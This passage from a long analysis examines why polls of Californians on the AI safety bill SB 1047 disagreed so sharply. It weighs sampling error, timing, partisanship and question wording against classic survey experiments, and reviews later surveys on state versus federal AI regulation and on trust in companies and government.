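| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 | 3.10 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 355 |
| AIPI, early August | 1,000 | 3.10 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 400 |
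| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 | 3.07 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 780 |
| YouGov, September | 1,136 | 2.91 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1,000 |
| PPIC, September | 1,071 | 2.99 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 700 |
| Chamber, August | 1,005 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 1.0 | 1,005 |

PPIC's survey is a useful benchmark because it covered likely California voters in the same season and its stated margin of error accounts for weighting, though the survey was not about the bill. Marquette Law School's *Mid-Sep 2024 Wisconsin Statewide Poll* (2024) is another benchmark. It reports a design effect of 1.79 and includes it in every margin of error.

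The Chamber's margin of error of 3.09 points doesn't account for weighting, and Rosenblatt's memo doesn't mention weighting. But online samples usually need some correction to match the electorate. The margin would have been 3.8 points with PPIC's design effect, 4.1 with Marquette's, and 5.2 with the one from AIPI's July poll.

Even the largest of these margins is far too small to account for the gap. The best pair to compare is AIPI's early August poll and the Chamber's, which surveyed Californians online less than a week apart. Net support was +40 in one and −18 in the other, a difference of 58 points. If *s* and *o* are the shares supporting and opposing, the standard error of net support is

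√(*D* × [*s* + *o* − (*s* − *o*)²] / *n*).

With a design effect of 2.5 for the AIPI poll and a pessimistic 2.8 for the Chamber poll, the standard errors are 4.3 and 4.4 points. The margin of error on the difference between the polls is then about 12 points, and the actual difference is almost five times as large.

### Dates, parties and the "neutral" option

A real change in opinion is also a poor explanation. AIPI finished its interviews on 5 August and Bold Decision began on 9 August, before Wiener announced his amendments. Net support was about the same in July, early August and September. Voters would have had to turn sharply against the bill within days and return to their earlier view a month later.

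Even if the Chamber reached a more conservative group of voters, no mix of parties could have produced its result with AIPI's question. In July, net support was +61 among Democrats, +27 among independents and +11 among Republicans, so an all-Republican sample would have shown about +11, 29 points above the Chamber's figure. Limiting the poll to likely voters doesn't explain the result either, since the joint poll with Ball was also limited to likely voters and found +37.

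The answer choices could account for more. The Chamber's poll offered "neutral" where AIPI's July poll offered "not sure", and 26% of the Chamber's respondents chose "neutral". If all of them would have supported the bill without that option, support would have been 54% and opposition 46%, for a net of +8. That is still 32 points below AIPI's result from the week before. It is very unlikely that all of them would have supported the bill, because they had just read only criticism of it.

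Even if sampling error also accounted for its full 12 points, about 20 of the 58 points would be left for the questions to explain. Their contribution is probably much larger. Differences between online panels might explain a few points, but the independent university poll, which had its own sample and wording, found net support of +42, close to AIPI's results. It would be odd if only the Chamber's sample had been very unrepresentative, and in the same direction as the argument in its question.

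### How much wording changes answers in experiments

Researchers have compared question wordings in split-ballot experiments for more than 80 years. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviewed earlier work on balanced questions, middle options, the treatment of "don't know" answers and the order of alternatives. The SB 1047 polls differed from one another in most of these ways.

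Some wording effects are as large as the gaps between the polls. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked whether a hate group should be able to hold a rally. Support was 85% when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech and 45% when it began by mentioning the risk of violence, a 40-point difference from a single phrase. Support for SB 1047 was 37 points lower in the Chamber's poll than in AIPI's the week before, and the Chamber's respondents had read several paragraphs of persuasive text.

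The choice of noun can have a similar effect. The General Social Survey asks some Americans about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". In the 1980s, over 60% of those asked about assistance to the poor thought the country spent too little on it, compared with fewer than 25% of those asked about welfare. "State bureaucrats" in the Chamber's question and "reasonable safeguards" in the supporters' paragraph may have worked the same way, by suggesting what to think of the people or rules they described.

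The name of a law can also matter. In 2016 California voters passed Proposition 58, which brought back bilingual education. Researchers who ran experiments in three statewide surveys found that many supporters didn't know the measure did this. They had responded to the words "English Proficiency" at the start of its ballot label, and some changed their minds when the researchers made the effect clear. The joint poll's question gave SB 1047's full title, which begins with "Safe and Secure Innovation". The July question did not, and its result was nearly the same. The title therefore probably didn't add much support, unless the stronger opposing argument in September offset its effect.

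#### One side or both

A survey question can include an opposing view in two ways. Formal balance only mentions that people may disagree, as in "do you support or oppose", while substantive balance adds a counterargument. *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales* summarizes telephone experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1981), in which formal balance made no significant difference. Adding a counterargument sometimes changed the answers, and the effect could depend on which counterargument was used.

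A later meta-analysis of other experiments found that formal balance did reduce agreement with the view a question had emphasized, for one question from 38.3% to 29.4%. But the Chamber, AIPI and YouGov polls all asked whether people would "support or oppose" the bill and differed in the arguments they presented, so formal balance can't explain the difference between their results.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how opinion changes when people read arguments from both sides. They had people rate how persuasive various arguments were, then gave randomly chosen groups different combinations of strong and weak ones. In an experiment on limiting urban growth, the strong arguments were preserving open space (for limits) and avoiding economic costs (against). A strong argument moved opinion when people read it alone. When people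 read strong arguments from both sides, opinion ended up near that of people who had read neither. A weak argument did little against a strong one and could even push people toward the opposing side.

This is a reason to trust the two-sided SB 1047 polls more than the one-sided ones, if the arguments they gave for and against the bill were about equally strong. In July they probably weren't, and even Ball's better argument in September was hard to follow. If opponents had chosen their own best case, net support might well have been below +37, though the experiments on other subjects can't show by how much.

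#### Earlier questions and middle options

An earlier question can change how people answer a later one. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters work in the country. Only 36% said yes when this question came first, but 73% did when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters in. Apparently people felt they should apply the same rule to both countries. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller difference, 55% against 75%.

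The Chamber's third question, about California leading the AI industry, could have put similar pressure on respondents to make their SB 1047 answer consistent with their answer to it. But Bold Decision asked everyone the questions in the same order, so the results can't separate the effect of the third question from that of the bill's description.

Middle options have more predictable effects. Schuman and Presser found that offering one usually increased the share choosing it by 10 to 20 points, while the ratio between the other answers tended to stay about the same. This suggests comparing only the people who took a side. The gap among them is still very large, with 38% supporting the bill in the Chamber's poll, 72% in AIPI's early August poll and 87% in YouGov's.

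"Neutral" also groups people who have considered the bill and would accept either outcome with people who have no idea. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), a guide to Schuman and Presser's findings, recommends offering "don't know" when a survey is meant to collect informed opinion. Bold Decision offered that option on two other questions but not on SB 1047.

These experiments are well known partly because their effects were so large, and many changes in wording make little difference. The experiments show that wording could produce gaps of the size seen in the SB 1047 polls, so it is a credible explanation once sampling error, timing and party are ruled out. They don't measure how much wording shifted the result of any particular poll.

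### Experiments with questions about AI

Recent experiments on AI allow a closer comparison. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each respondent compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

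Respondents chose a proposal roughly 56% of the time when its stated purpose was safety and 44% when it was innovation. This difference of 12 percentage points was about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. The Chamber left out SB 1047's safety purpose, which is the kind of information that mattered most to respondents in this experiment.

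The 12 points can't simply be added to the Chamber's 28%, because people were choosing between two regulations and could not reject both. When they rated each proposal separately, even the less popular features averaged above the middle of the scale. Lundgren and Tallberg had also given everyone a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks beforehand, so respondents already had safety in mind when they saw a proposal aimed at innovation, whereas the Chamber's respondents had read only about benefits.

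*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a larger effect. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning there was something it was like to be that model. One group read that safeguards were in place, another read that there were none, and a control group read nothing about safeguards. All three groups then rated their reaction on a scale from opposition to support. The table shows the public's answers, with about 250 people in each group.

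| Version | Support, % | Oppose, % | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguards | 20.9 | 60.5 | −39.5 |
| Safeguards not mentioned | 41.6 | 34.0 | +7.6 |
| Safeguards in place | 48.5 | 30.0 | +18.5 |

Net support differs by 58 points between the top and bottom rows, which is coincidentally the same as the gap between AIPI's early August poll and the Chamber's. Learning that safeguards were missing had a much larger effect than learning that they existed. If people react more to bad news than to good, that might help explain why the Chamber's question moved answers further from the two-sided results than the supporters' paragraph did. But the experiment was about a very different subject, so this explanation is only tentative.

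The respondents in this experiment had good reason to answer differently, because a company without safeguards is worse than one with them. Similarly, someone could sensibly support a law that made large AI companies test for catastrophic risks and oppose one that fined small startups for disobeying bureaucrats. The Binder and Chamber polls partly measured opinions of two different laws, only one of which closely resembled SB 1047.

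### Whether California or Washington should regulate

The polls also seemed to disagree about who should regulate AI, but this disagreement is easier to explain because each pollster offered a different set of options. The table gives the results in percent.

| Poll | For state action | Alternative | State | Alternative | Unsure or neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIPI, July | California should lead on regulating AI | California should avoid harsh regulations | 57 | 16 | 27 |
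| Chamber, August | State level is best | Federal level is best | 25 | 51 | 24 |
| AIPI with Ball, September | California should lead if Congress does nothing | Only the federal government should regulate | 47 | 34 | 19 |

AIPI's July question did not mention the federal government. It told respondents that some people thought California should lead because it was a center of innovation, while others feared that overly harsh rules would drive companies out. Few people want rules they have just heard called "overly harsh", so the wording favored the answer about companies leaving. The answer that California should lead still won easily, although among Republicans its lead was only 38% to 29%. The Chamber also appealed to California's leading position, but for the opposite purpose, when it asked about leading the AI industry.

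The Chamber's question was simple and offered "don't know" as an answer. Its weaknesses were that it came directly after the criticism of SB 1047 in the survey and had no option for both levels of government. Rosenblatt's heading claimed that Californians wanted the federal government to set AI policy and "not California". This went further than the answers, because someone who thinks federal rules would be best may still want California to act in the meantime.

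The joint poll asked what should happen if Congress didn't act. California action led the federal option by 47% to 34%, even though, according to AIPI's summary, the federal option included an argument that a "patchwork" of confusing state laws would discourage innovation. If this poll and the Chamber's both represented likely voters accurately, at least 22% of them (the 47% minus the 25% in the Chamber's poll who considered the state level best) wanted California to act if Congress didn't, but didn't consider the state level best.

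In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked 1,330 people nationwide a short question with no arguments. 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. The federal share is almost identical to the Chamber's 51%, which is decent evidence that the Chamber's result on this point didn't depend on its earlier questions, though Annenberg's poll was national and came a year and a half later.

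People can support federal leadership on AI and still oppose blocking state regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports a November 2025 YouGov poll on a proposal to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" through a military spending bill. In the poll, 19% favored the proposal and 57% opposed it. The mention of a military bill may have put off some respondents who would have accepted the same rule in a separate law.

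An earlier national poll of 1,022 voters included the option that the Chamber had left out, regulation by both the states and the federal government. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from May 2025, reports that 73% wanted both to regulate AI and 59% opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation. Both organizations argued against such bans, so they had a reason to publicize these results.

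One of the oldest experiments on question wording tested "forbid," a word similar to "block." In 1940 Donald Rugg compared two ways of asking Americans about public speeches against democracy. *It Depends How You Ask* gives both questions, which differ only in whether the country should "allow" or "forbid" the speeches. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, yet 62% would not allow the speeches and 46% would forbid them. Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Schuman and Presser found a similar gap in the 1970s, when fewer people favored a ban under either wording.

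"Should the federal government take the lead?" and "Should Congress block states?" differ more in meaning than "not allow" and "forbid" do, because federal leadership can leave room for state laws. Some of the gap between the answers therefore comes from the substance of the questions, not their wording. But the experiment is a reason not to treat the 57% opposition to "blocking" as the exact level of support for state regulation.

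### The missing split-ballot test

No split-ballot experiment on SB 1047 appears to have been published. AIPI may have randomized the order of arguments in September, but its release doesn't report results separately for each order. David Binder Research asked about support twice, but gave everyone the same extra information in between. Neither poll shows how much its sponsor's wording changed answers to the main question.

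A test would not have needed a larger survey. In a poll of 1,000 people, a pollster could have given the supporters' paragraph to a random half and the Chamber's three sentences to the other half. With simple random samples, the margin of error on the difference would have been

98 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 6.2 points,

or about 7.6 points with PPIC's design effect. A difference anywhere near the 49 points between the Binder and Chamber polls would have been unmistakable.

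Four groups of 250 would have been more informative. The first could have read a plain description of the bill, the second the Chamber's sentences alone, the third the same sentences after the question about jobs, and the fourth a two-sided question approved by supporters and opponents. With the same allowance for weighting, the margin of error on a comparison between any two groups would have been about 11 points, small enough to separate a large effect of the jobs question from the effect of the sentences about the bill.

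A pollster could also have asked for voters' opinions before and after presenting the arguments. The experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed participants before and after they read a briefing packet. For some topics, the second survey used different but comparable questions to avoid repetition. On SB 1047, asking before presenting the arguments would also have shown how many voters already had an opinion.

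## Later surveys of Californians on AI regulation

Pollsters had little reason to ask about SB 1047 after Newsom vetoed it, but they kept asking Californians about AI. Sponsors of the 2024 polls had variously claimed that voters want AI regulated, distrust technology companies, fear that regulation will reduce jobs and investment, or prefer federal rules. The later surveys can be used to test these broader claims, though they can't show what voters thought of the bill.

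### The Carnegie survey of 2025

The broadest of these surveys came from Carnegie California, a program of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,601 adults, whom YouGov surveyed in English and Spanish between 27 June and 24 July 2025. The margin of error was 3.4 points. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, paid for the work. The advisers included an officer of TechEquity, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, but the Carnegie team alone chose the questions.

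On regulation, 77% agreed that government should make AI companies run safety tests on their most advanced systems and set out in detail how they would prevent harm. Of the whole sample, 57% agreed strongly. The figure matches the Action Fund's 77% by coincidence, but the comparison is useful because respondents in May 2024 had just read about biological weapons and a failing power grid, while the Carnegie statement as reported mentions no disasters. Safety testing therefore seems popular even without frightening examples. However, agreeing with a principle is easier than supporting a particular proposal, and the statement mentioned no costs and didn't specify which government would act.

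Only one of the survey's statements on regulation, that safety should take priority over innovation, involved a trade-off. 53% of respondents strongly agreed with it and 3% strongly disagreed. Strong agreement was 60% among Democrats and 46% among Republicans. This supports AIPI's finding that safety arguments were more persuasive than arguments about innovation, though the choice was abstract and respondents did not have to say how much innovation they would give up.

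Respondents favored a state policy to protect whistleblowers at technology companies by 79% to 8%. Only 45% supported a public computing cluster like SB 1047's CalCompute, and more Republicans opposed it than supported it. In July 2024, AIPI had asked different questions and also found the public computing platform to be among the least popular parts of the bill.

The survey also asked which AI risks worried people most. Privacy came first, at 72%, followed by spam and fraud (65%), misinformation (64%) and cybersecurity (61%). The use of AI to build or acquire chemical, biological or radiological weapons, one of the main dangers SB 1047 addressed, came near the bottom at 38%. Klaus and colleagues leave open whether this was a considered judgment or a sign that fewer people had heard of the danger. Either way, many of the people who wanted companies to test their models for safety were probably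 thinking of more ordinary harms than those the bill was meant to prevent.

### Strong laws or trust in companies

TechEquity commissioned an online survey of 1,400 California adults, conducted from 29 April to 8 May 2025. The margin of error was 3.1 points, according to TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025). In the main question on regulation, described in the longer *California AI Compass*, respondents could say that strong laws were needed to make AI safe and secure because voluntary guidelines weren't enough, or that companies should be trusted to innovate responsibly "without government interference". Of the respondents, 70% chose the first answer and 18% the second.

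The question gave respondents an extreme alternative. It did not include a narrower law or a federal one, which many of SB 1047's opponents wanted. The 70% is good evidence that few Californians want no regulation at all, but much weaker evidence of support for any particular law.

The survey also tested campaign messages, including one from the industry's side. The researchers sorted respondents by attitude into five groups, and only one group, 14% of the sample, rated the industry's message highest. Even in that group, more people chose strong laws (48%) than trusting companies (37%). Another group, 23% of the sample, gave the industry's message an average score of 75% for how convincing it was, yet 70% of them still wanted strong laws. People can evidently find an argument against regulation convincing and still support regulation. This fits Colson and Ball's poll, in which more people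 supported the bill than sided with its supporters on the arguments.

After respondents received more material about three policies, support rose from 81% to 86% for privacy protection, from 73% to 80% for civil rights protection, and from 73% to 78% for anti-discrimination rules. *California AI Compass* concludes that support for such policies "is reinforced by knowledge". But it also describes the material as "messaging", so the increases reflect the effect of campaign messages at least as much as the effect of knowledge. The Action Fund's poll had found a similar five-point rise in 2024.

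DHM Research, a nonpartisan firm, found even higher support for narrower rules. Its *DHM California Pulse Survey* (2026) asked 500 California residents in April 2026 about three proposals. Support was 85% for banning sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent, 85% for labeling political ads made or altered with AI, and 84% for requiring companies to disclose their training data. Opposition to each was 10%. The questions mentioned no drawbacks, and none of the proposals dealt with catastrophic risk, so the results provide little evidence about opinion on SB 1047.

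### SB 53 and the poll in California's 23rd district

Wiener's next bill on the largest AI models, SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, the bill required the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the governor's office within 15 days. A California State Assembly analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor", with a focus on transparency.

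No published poll appears to have asked Californians about SB 53 by name. The Carnegie statement about testing and safety plans, which YouGov put to respondents while the bill was before the legislature, comes fairly close. But it combined a duty to test, which was central to SB 1047, with a duty to publish safety plans, which was central to SB 53, so the results can't separate support for one from support for the other.

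In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, hired Public Policy Polling to survey Republican Jay Obernolte's congressional district about keeping California's existing AI laws, which presumably included SB 53. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were behind a federal AI bill. According to the group's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), the bill would block states from making or enforcing any law related to the development of an AI model.

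Public Policy Polling surveyed 866 likely primary voters on 14–15 May, 90% of them by text message and the rest by landline. Its *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) gives the full wording. The pollster told respondents that Obernolte's legislation would "weaken or water down" California laws that protect people from "massive loss to human life, biological weapons, and chemical weapons". It then asked whether Congress should weaken the laws "that aim to protect people from AI's most dangerous harms" or keep them. Of the respondents, 56% said to keep them, 16% said to weaken them and 29% were not sure.

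This question was as one-sided as the Chamber's in 2024. It included no argument for the federal bill, such as the benefit to companies of following one set of rules. It also labeled one answer choice "weaken", the sponsor's description of the bill's effect. Few people would choose to weaken protection from biological weapons, but surprisingly many were unsure. Perhaps they suspected there was more to the matter, or had no view on a federal bill they had never heard of.

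The poll offers some support for the claim that AI regulation appeals to both parties. Its respondents had voted for Trump over Harris by 55% to 39%, and only 16% chose the weaker laws. A fair question would probably have produced a smaller majority for keeping the stronger laws, but it is hard to say how much smaller.

A later question asked how respondents would feel about a candidate who voted to weaken "potentially life-saving AI guardrails". Forty-three percent said they would be less likely to support the candidate, and 9% said more likely. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported the 43% as the response to weakening "those California laws" and omitted "potentially life-saving". This presented the answer to a loaded question as an opinion about legislation, as poll sponsors on both sides had done in 2024.

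### Trust in companies and in government

Only 25% of likely voters in the Action Fund's 2024 poll trusted technology companies to focus adequately on safety. Distrust was similar in the Carnegie survey, where 59% disagreed that companies would build and use AI systems in ways that protected respondents' personal data, including 37% who disagreed strongly.

A poll for Politico with two research centers at the University of California, Berkeley, the Citrin Center and the Possibility Lab, surveyed 1,445 registered voters between 28 July and 12 August 2025, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. According to *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025), 58% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats would trust American technology companies to make good policy decisions about how AI should be developed and regulated. Both figures are well above the 25% for all voters in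 the Action Fund's poll.

Opinion may have shifted, especially among Republicans as technology companies moved closer to the Trump administration, but the questions also differed. A voter might think companies understand AI well enough to make sensible policy and still doubt that they put safety first. The Action Fund's figure therefore shouldn't be read as general distrust of the companies on AI.

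Californians did not trust government much either. The Politico poll asked voters about the two parties, the state government and the federal government, and no more than half trusted any one of them. In TechEquity's survey, 35% trusted the state government to control AI and 59% did not, while 32% trusted the federal government and 64% did not. People in TechEquity's focus groups worried that the industry had too much influence over legislators. Distrust of officials may help explain why the Chamber's reference to "state bureaucrats" was effective, even though most voters wanted AI regulated.

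### Jobs and investment

The Chamber's 2024 memo claimed that likely voters were greatly concerned that laws like SB 1047 would hurt jobs and the economy. None of the later surveys of Californians asked what regulation would do to jobs, so they didn't test this claim directly. They asked about the effects of AI itself, and the results are mixed on how well the Chamber's message matched public opinion.

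Some later survey results support the Chamber's findings. In the Carnegie survey, 70% considered AI important to the nation's economic growth and competitiveness, and 66% considered it important to the state's. Respondents gave these answers without being told to expect millions of jobs, as the Chamber's respondents had been before 80% of them agreed that California should lead the industry. In November 2024 the Chamber's annual poll of 1,014 voters found that more than 90% wanted California to do more to attract and keep businesses. According to the Chamber, 45% said major employers had left their community for another state in recent years. Many of these voters would have found a warning about companies leaving plausible.

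The same poll found that 37% expected AI to affect their own lives positively over the next few years and 29% expected it to affect them negatively. A year earlier, 27% had expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. A month after the poll, Jefferson Public Radio's *Just over half of Californians have negative views of AI* (2024) reported that a PPIC survey had found more negative than positive views. Both results may be right, since people's general view of AI can differ from how they expect it to affect their own lives.

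Respondents were much more pessimistic when asked about work. The Dallas Express article *AI Job Losses Loom Large for 63% of Voters* reports a February 2026 Emerson College poll of 1,000 likely California voters. The table compares the poll's results with those of other surveys, in percent. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Survey | Subject | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
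| Klaus and colleagues, summer 2025 | California's economy in the next three years | 27 | 31 |
| Klaus and colleagues, summer 2025 | Local job market in the next three years | – | 50 |
| Emerson College, February 2026 | Number of jobs in respondents' own industry | 7.9 | 63 |
| DHM Research, April 2026 | AI industry's effect on California's economy | 31 | 44 |
| DHM Research, April 2026 | AI industry's effect on good-paying jobs in California | 20 | 55 |

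Californians worried less about their own jobs. About two-thirds of PPIC's respondents in 2024 weren't concerned that AI would lead their employers to cut their jobs or hours. In the Carnegie survey, 64% of employed people were not too or not at all concerned about losing their job to AI within three years. But half of the 1,025 registered voters in an April 2025 poll for Politico and the Citrin Center thought AI was harming traditional jobs, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *California Voters Are Straying From Their Dem Leaders, Poll Finds*.

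The Chamber's argument depended on voters seeing AI as a source of jobs that regulation might drive away. By 2026 more of them saw the industry as a threat to good jobs. That would probably weaken the argument today, but these surveys can't show how voters would have weighed it in 2024. The Chamber launched an advertising campaign in August 2025 against "uneven, only-in-California regulations", and CalChamber's announcement of the campaign cited no poll.

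### State or federal rules

Industry-funded polls contradicted the advocates' polls mainly on who should regulate AI. In a poll commissioned by TechNet, a network of technology executives, Morning Consult surveyed 2,056 registered voters nationwide on 3–4 June 2025. TechNet's *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* reports that 76% preferred a single national policy for developing AI models "after hearing about options". It also reports that 67% thought a "patchwork" of state laws would make it harder for the United States to keep up, and 69% thought it would entrench big developers and make it harder for startups to compete.

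That last argument resembles Ball's objection to SB 1047 but applies to state laws in general. The word "patchwork" already implies disorder, and TechNet's published findings include no argument for letting states act first. A few weeks earlier, most voters in the poll for Common Sense Media had wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. The two results are consistent if many people want a national standard that their state can add to. In TechNet's own poll, 70% agreed that national standards could leave states room to address their residents' concerns.

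Neither poll was limited to Californians. The Carnegie survey was, but it didn't ask respondents to choose between the state and federal governments. It found that 67% agreed that making AI safe had to be a "nationwide effort" across government, industry, universities and civil society, which is compatible with either level taking the lead. (The survey's age breakdown for this question must contain an error, because it puts strong agreement at 97% among people aged 45 and over and 69% among younger people, both above the total.)

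TechEquity's researchers claimed "a clear mandate for state-led regulation", partly because Californians were "9 points more likely" to trust the state government than the federal one. Nine points was the difference in net trust, but the share who trusted the state government was three points higher, and a majority distrusted each government.

DHM Research asked the most direct question, which was whether California should lead in setting AI rules "even if they differ from national standards", or whether rules should mostly be national "to avoid a patchwork of state laws". In response, 42% chose California, 38% chose national rules, and 20% were unsure. The wording slightly favored national rules, since it gave a reason for that option and a drawback for the other. But California's four-point lead is well within the margin of error for the lead, which is about 8 points before accounting for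 weighting. DHM Research's *Californians Are Using AI at Work, But Still Doubt Its Payoff* describes this as "a real disagreement about jurisdiction" alongside consensus on particular rules.

An even split is far from the two-to-one majority for federal policy that the Chamber reported in 2024. The Chamber's figure could still have been accurate at the time, because the questions differed and the presidency had since passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The change of president alone could have made federal rules less attractive in a mostly Democratic state.

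## What voters' answers about a technical bill can show

People have read the 2024 polls as proof of settled public opinion, as a product of how the questions were worded, and as a trial run for a campaign. Some research supports each reading, and a legislator would draw different advice from each.

### The case for a mandate

Colson called the results a "decisive public mandate for AI regulation" in the AI Policy Institute's July press release. Lovely argued that California's legislators, about two-thirds of whom had voted for SB 1047, were reflecting their constituents' will or "even moderating" it. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed the veto on a pressure campaign by the technology industry.

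In the best version of this argument, voters choose the goal and elect legislators to work out the means, so they don't have to understand the bill. People can want safe bridges without knowing how inspectors test steel. Majorities supported safety rules under several wordings and in both parties, and other surveys found that people distrusted AI companies. The one poll with the opposite result didn't mention safety in its question. A legislator could reasonably conclude that constituents wanted something done.

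But voters can want something done about AI without wanting this bill. Colson claimed a mandate for "AI regulation" in July and for a particular version of SB 1047 in August. The second claim is much stronger and needs much stronger evidence. A mandate also suggests that voters would punish a politician who ignored it, but AIPI conceded in the mission description attached to its September release that AI was less salient as a political issue than other topics.

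### Opinions made up on the spot

A skeptic would reply that most respondents first heard of SB 1047 from the poll question, so they had no opinion on it to reveal. In the classic account of such answers, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) argued that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. Many of these people answer survey questions anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Converse called such answers "non-attitudes".

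His evidence came from a survey of the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of this research, reports that the correlation between people's answers two years apart was only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation over four years should have been lower than over two, but it was typically about the same.

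Converse therefore proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answers should be useless for predicting their 1960 answers. This prediction held almost exactly for a question about whether to leave electric power and housing to private business, and roughly for the others.

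The same model limits how much of the support for SB 1047 could have been guesswork. Suppose that among the people who took a side, a share *a* had a real opinion, a share *s* of those were in favor, and everyone else tossed a coin. Then

support among those who took a side = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) / 2.

In AIPI's July poll this support was 75%, so *a* must have been at least 0.5, even if everyone with a real opinion was in favor (*s* = 1). In the university poll it was 79.5%, so *a* must have been at least 0.59. At least half of the people who took a side in these polls were therefore responding to something rather than answering at random. They may have been responding only to the wording of the question, because the Chamber's respondents opposed the bill by 62% to 38%, which coin tosses can't explain either.

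Other researchers disputed Converse's interpretation. Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews and attributed most of the inconsistency to vague questions that people with stable attitudes struggled to answer. Smith concluded that non-attitudes are common but that no sharp line separates them from weak opinions, or weak opinions from firm ones. Many Californians were probably somewhere between having no attitude and having a firm opinion on SB 1047, with a view about technology companies but none about the bill.

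### The law that did not exist

In 1978 George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* (2017) explains that the researchers had invented the act. According to Smith, 33% of their Cincinnati-area sample gave an opinion. When Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, 26% to 31% did.

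Most of these people had some basis for their answers. Many respondents wanted to curb inflation and supported the Monetary Control Act, one of the obscure bills, because they guessed from its name that it would do so. It actually dealt with bank regulation. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found the same habit in Britain. People worked out what the question probably meant and answered that, drawing partly on their party loyalties. Those who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a nonexistent issue, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to.

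Respondents to the SB 1047 polls probably reasoned in much the same way, supporting the bill because they wanted protection from AI disasters and thought the bill would provide it. But they learned what the bill would do from the pollster's description instead of guessing it from a name. That also explains why so many more of them answered. Two-thirds of Bishop's respondents declined to take a side, whereas 72% to 90% took one in the SB 1047 polls that published both support and opposition.

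Voters' answers depended on how the question described the bill. If the description was accurate, the answer was still a real judgment, though perhaps a weakly held one.

### How many voters had heard of SB 1047

No published poll appears to have asked voters whether they had heard of SB 1047. The closest question, in Rosenblatt's memo for the Chamber, was about how much people had heard of AI in general. Someone could have read about ChatGPT every week that summer without coming across a state bill on the safety of large models.

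People often have opinions on subjects whose basic facts they don't know. Smith describes a 1956 study that tested whether adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, knew the facts behind four issues. Between 60% and 80% didn't know the facts or got them wrong, and 62% to 83% of those who missed a basic fact still had an opinion. In a Gallup poll from the 1970s, 96% had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget. A quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time, and another 8% wrongly thought it was.

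The share of "not sure" answers is a poor substitute for a question about awareness. According to Smith, offering the option typically raises that share by 20 to 25 points. Some people who choose it know the subject well but are torn. In national election surveys from 1956 and 1960 that recorded these people separately, they made up between a third and two-fifths of those who didn't take a side. So the 28% undecided in the university poll could include some people who had followed the bill closely, while many who had never heard of it gave a definite answer.

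The pollsters could have settled this by asking respondents, before describing the bill, whether they had heard of it. Even if only 15% of 1,000 respondents had, the margin of error for those 150 people would have been about 8 points before weighting, small enough to show whether they clearly supported the bill.

### Mixed feelings

The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a different explanation of why people's answers change. In their view, most people have a mixture of partly inconsistent ideas rather than a fixed opinion or no opinion at all. They called these ideas "considerations" and argued that people build an answer from whichever ones come to mind.

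Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, tested this with telephone interviews of 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June. The interviewers asked about government guarantees of a standard of living, aid to Black Americans, and the level of government services. Half of the sample answered each question and then immediately described what had been on their minds. The other half had to stop and think aloud before answering.

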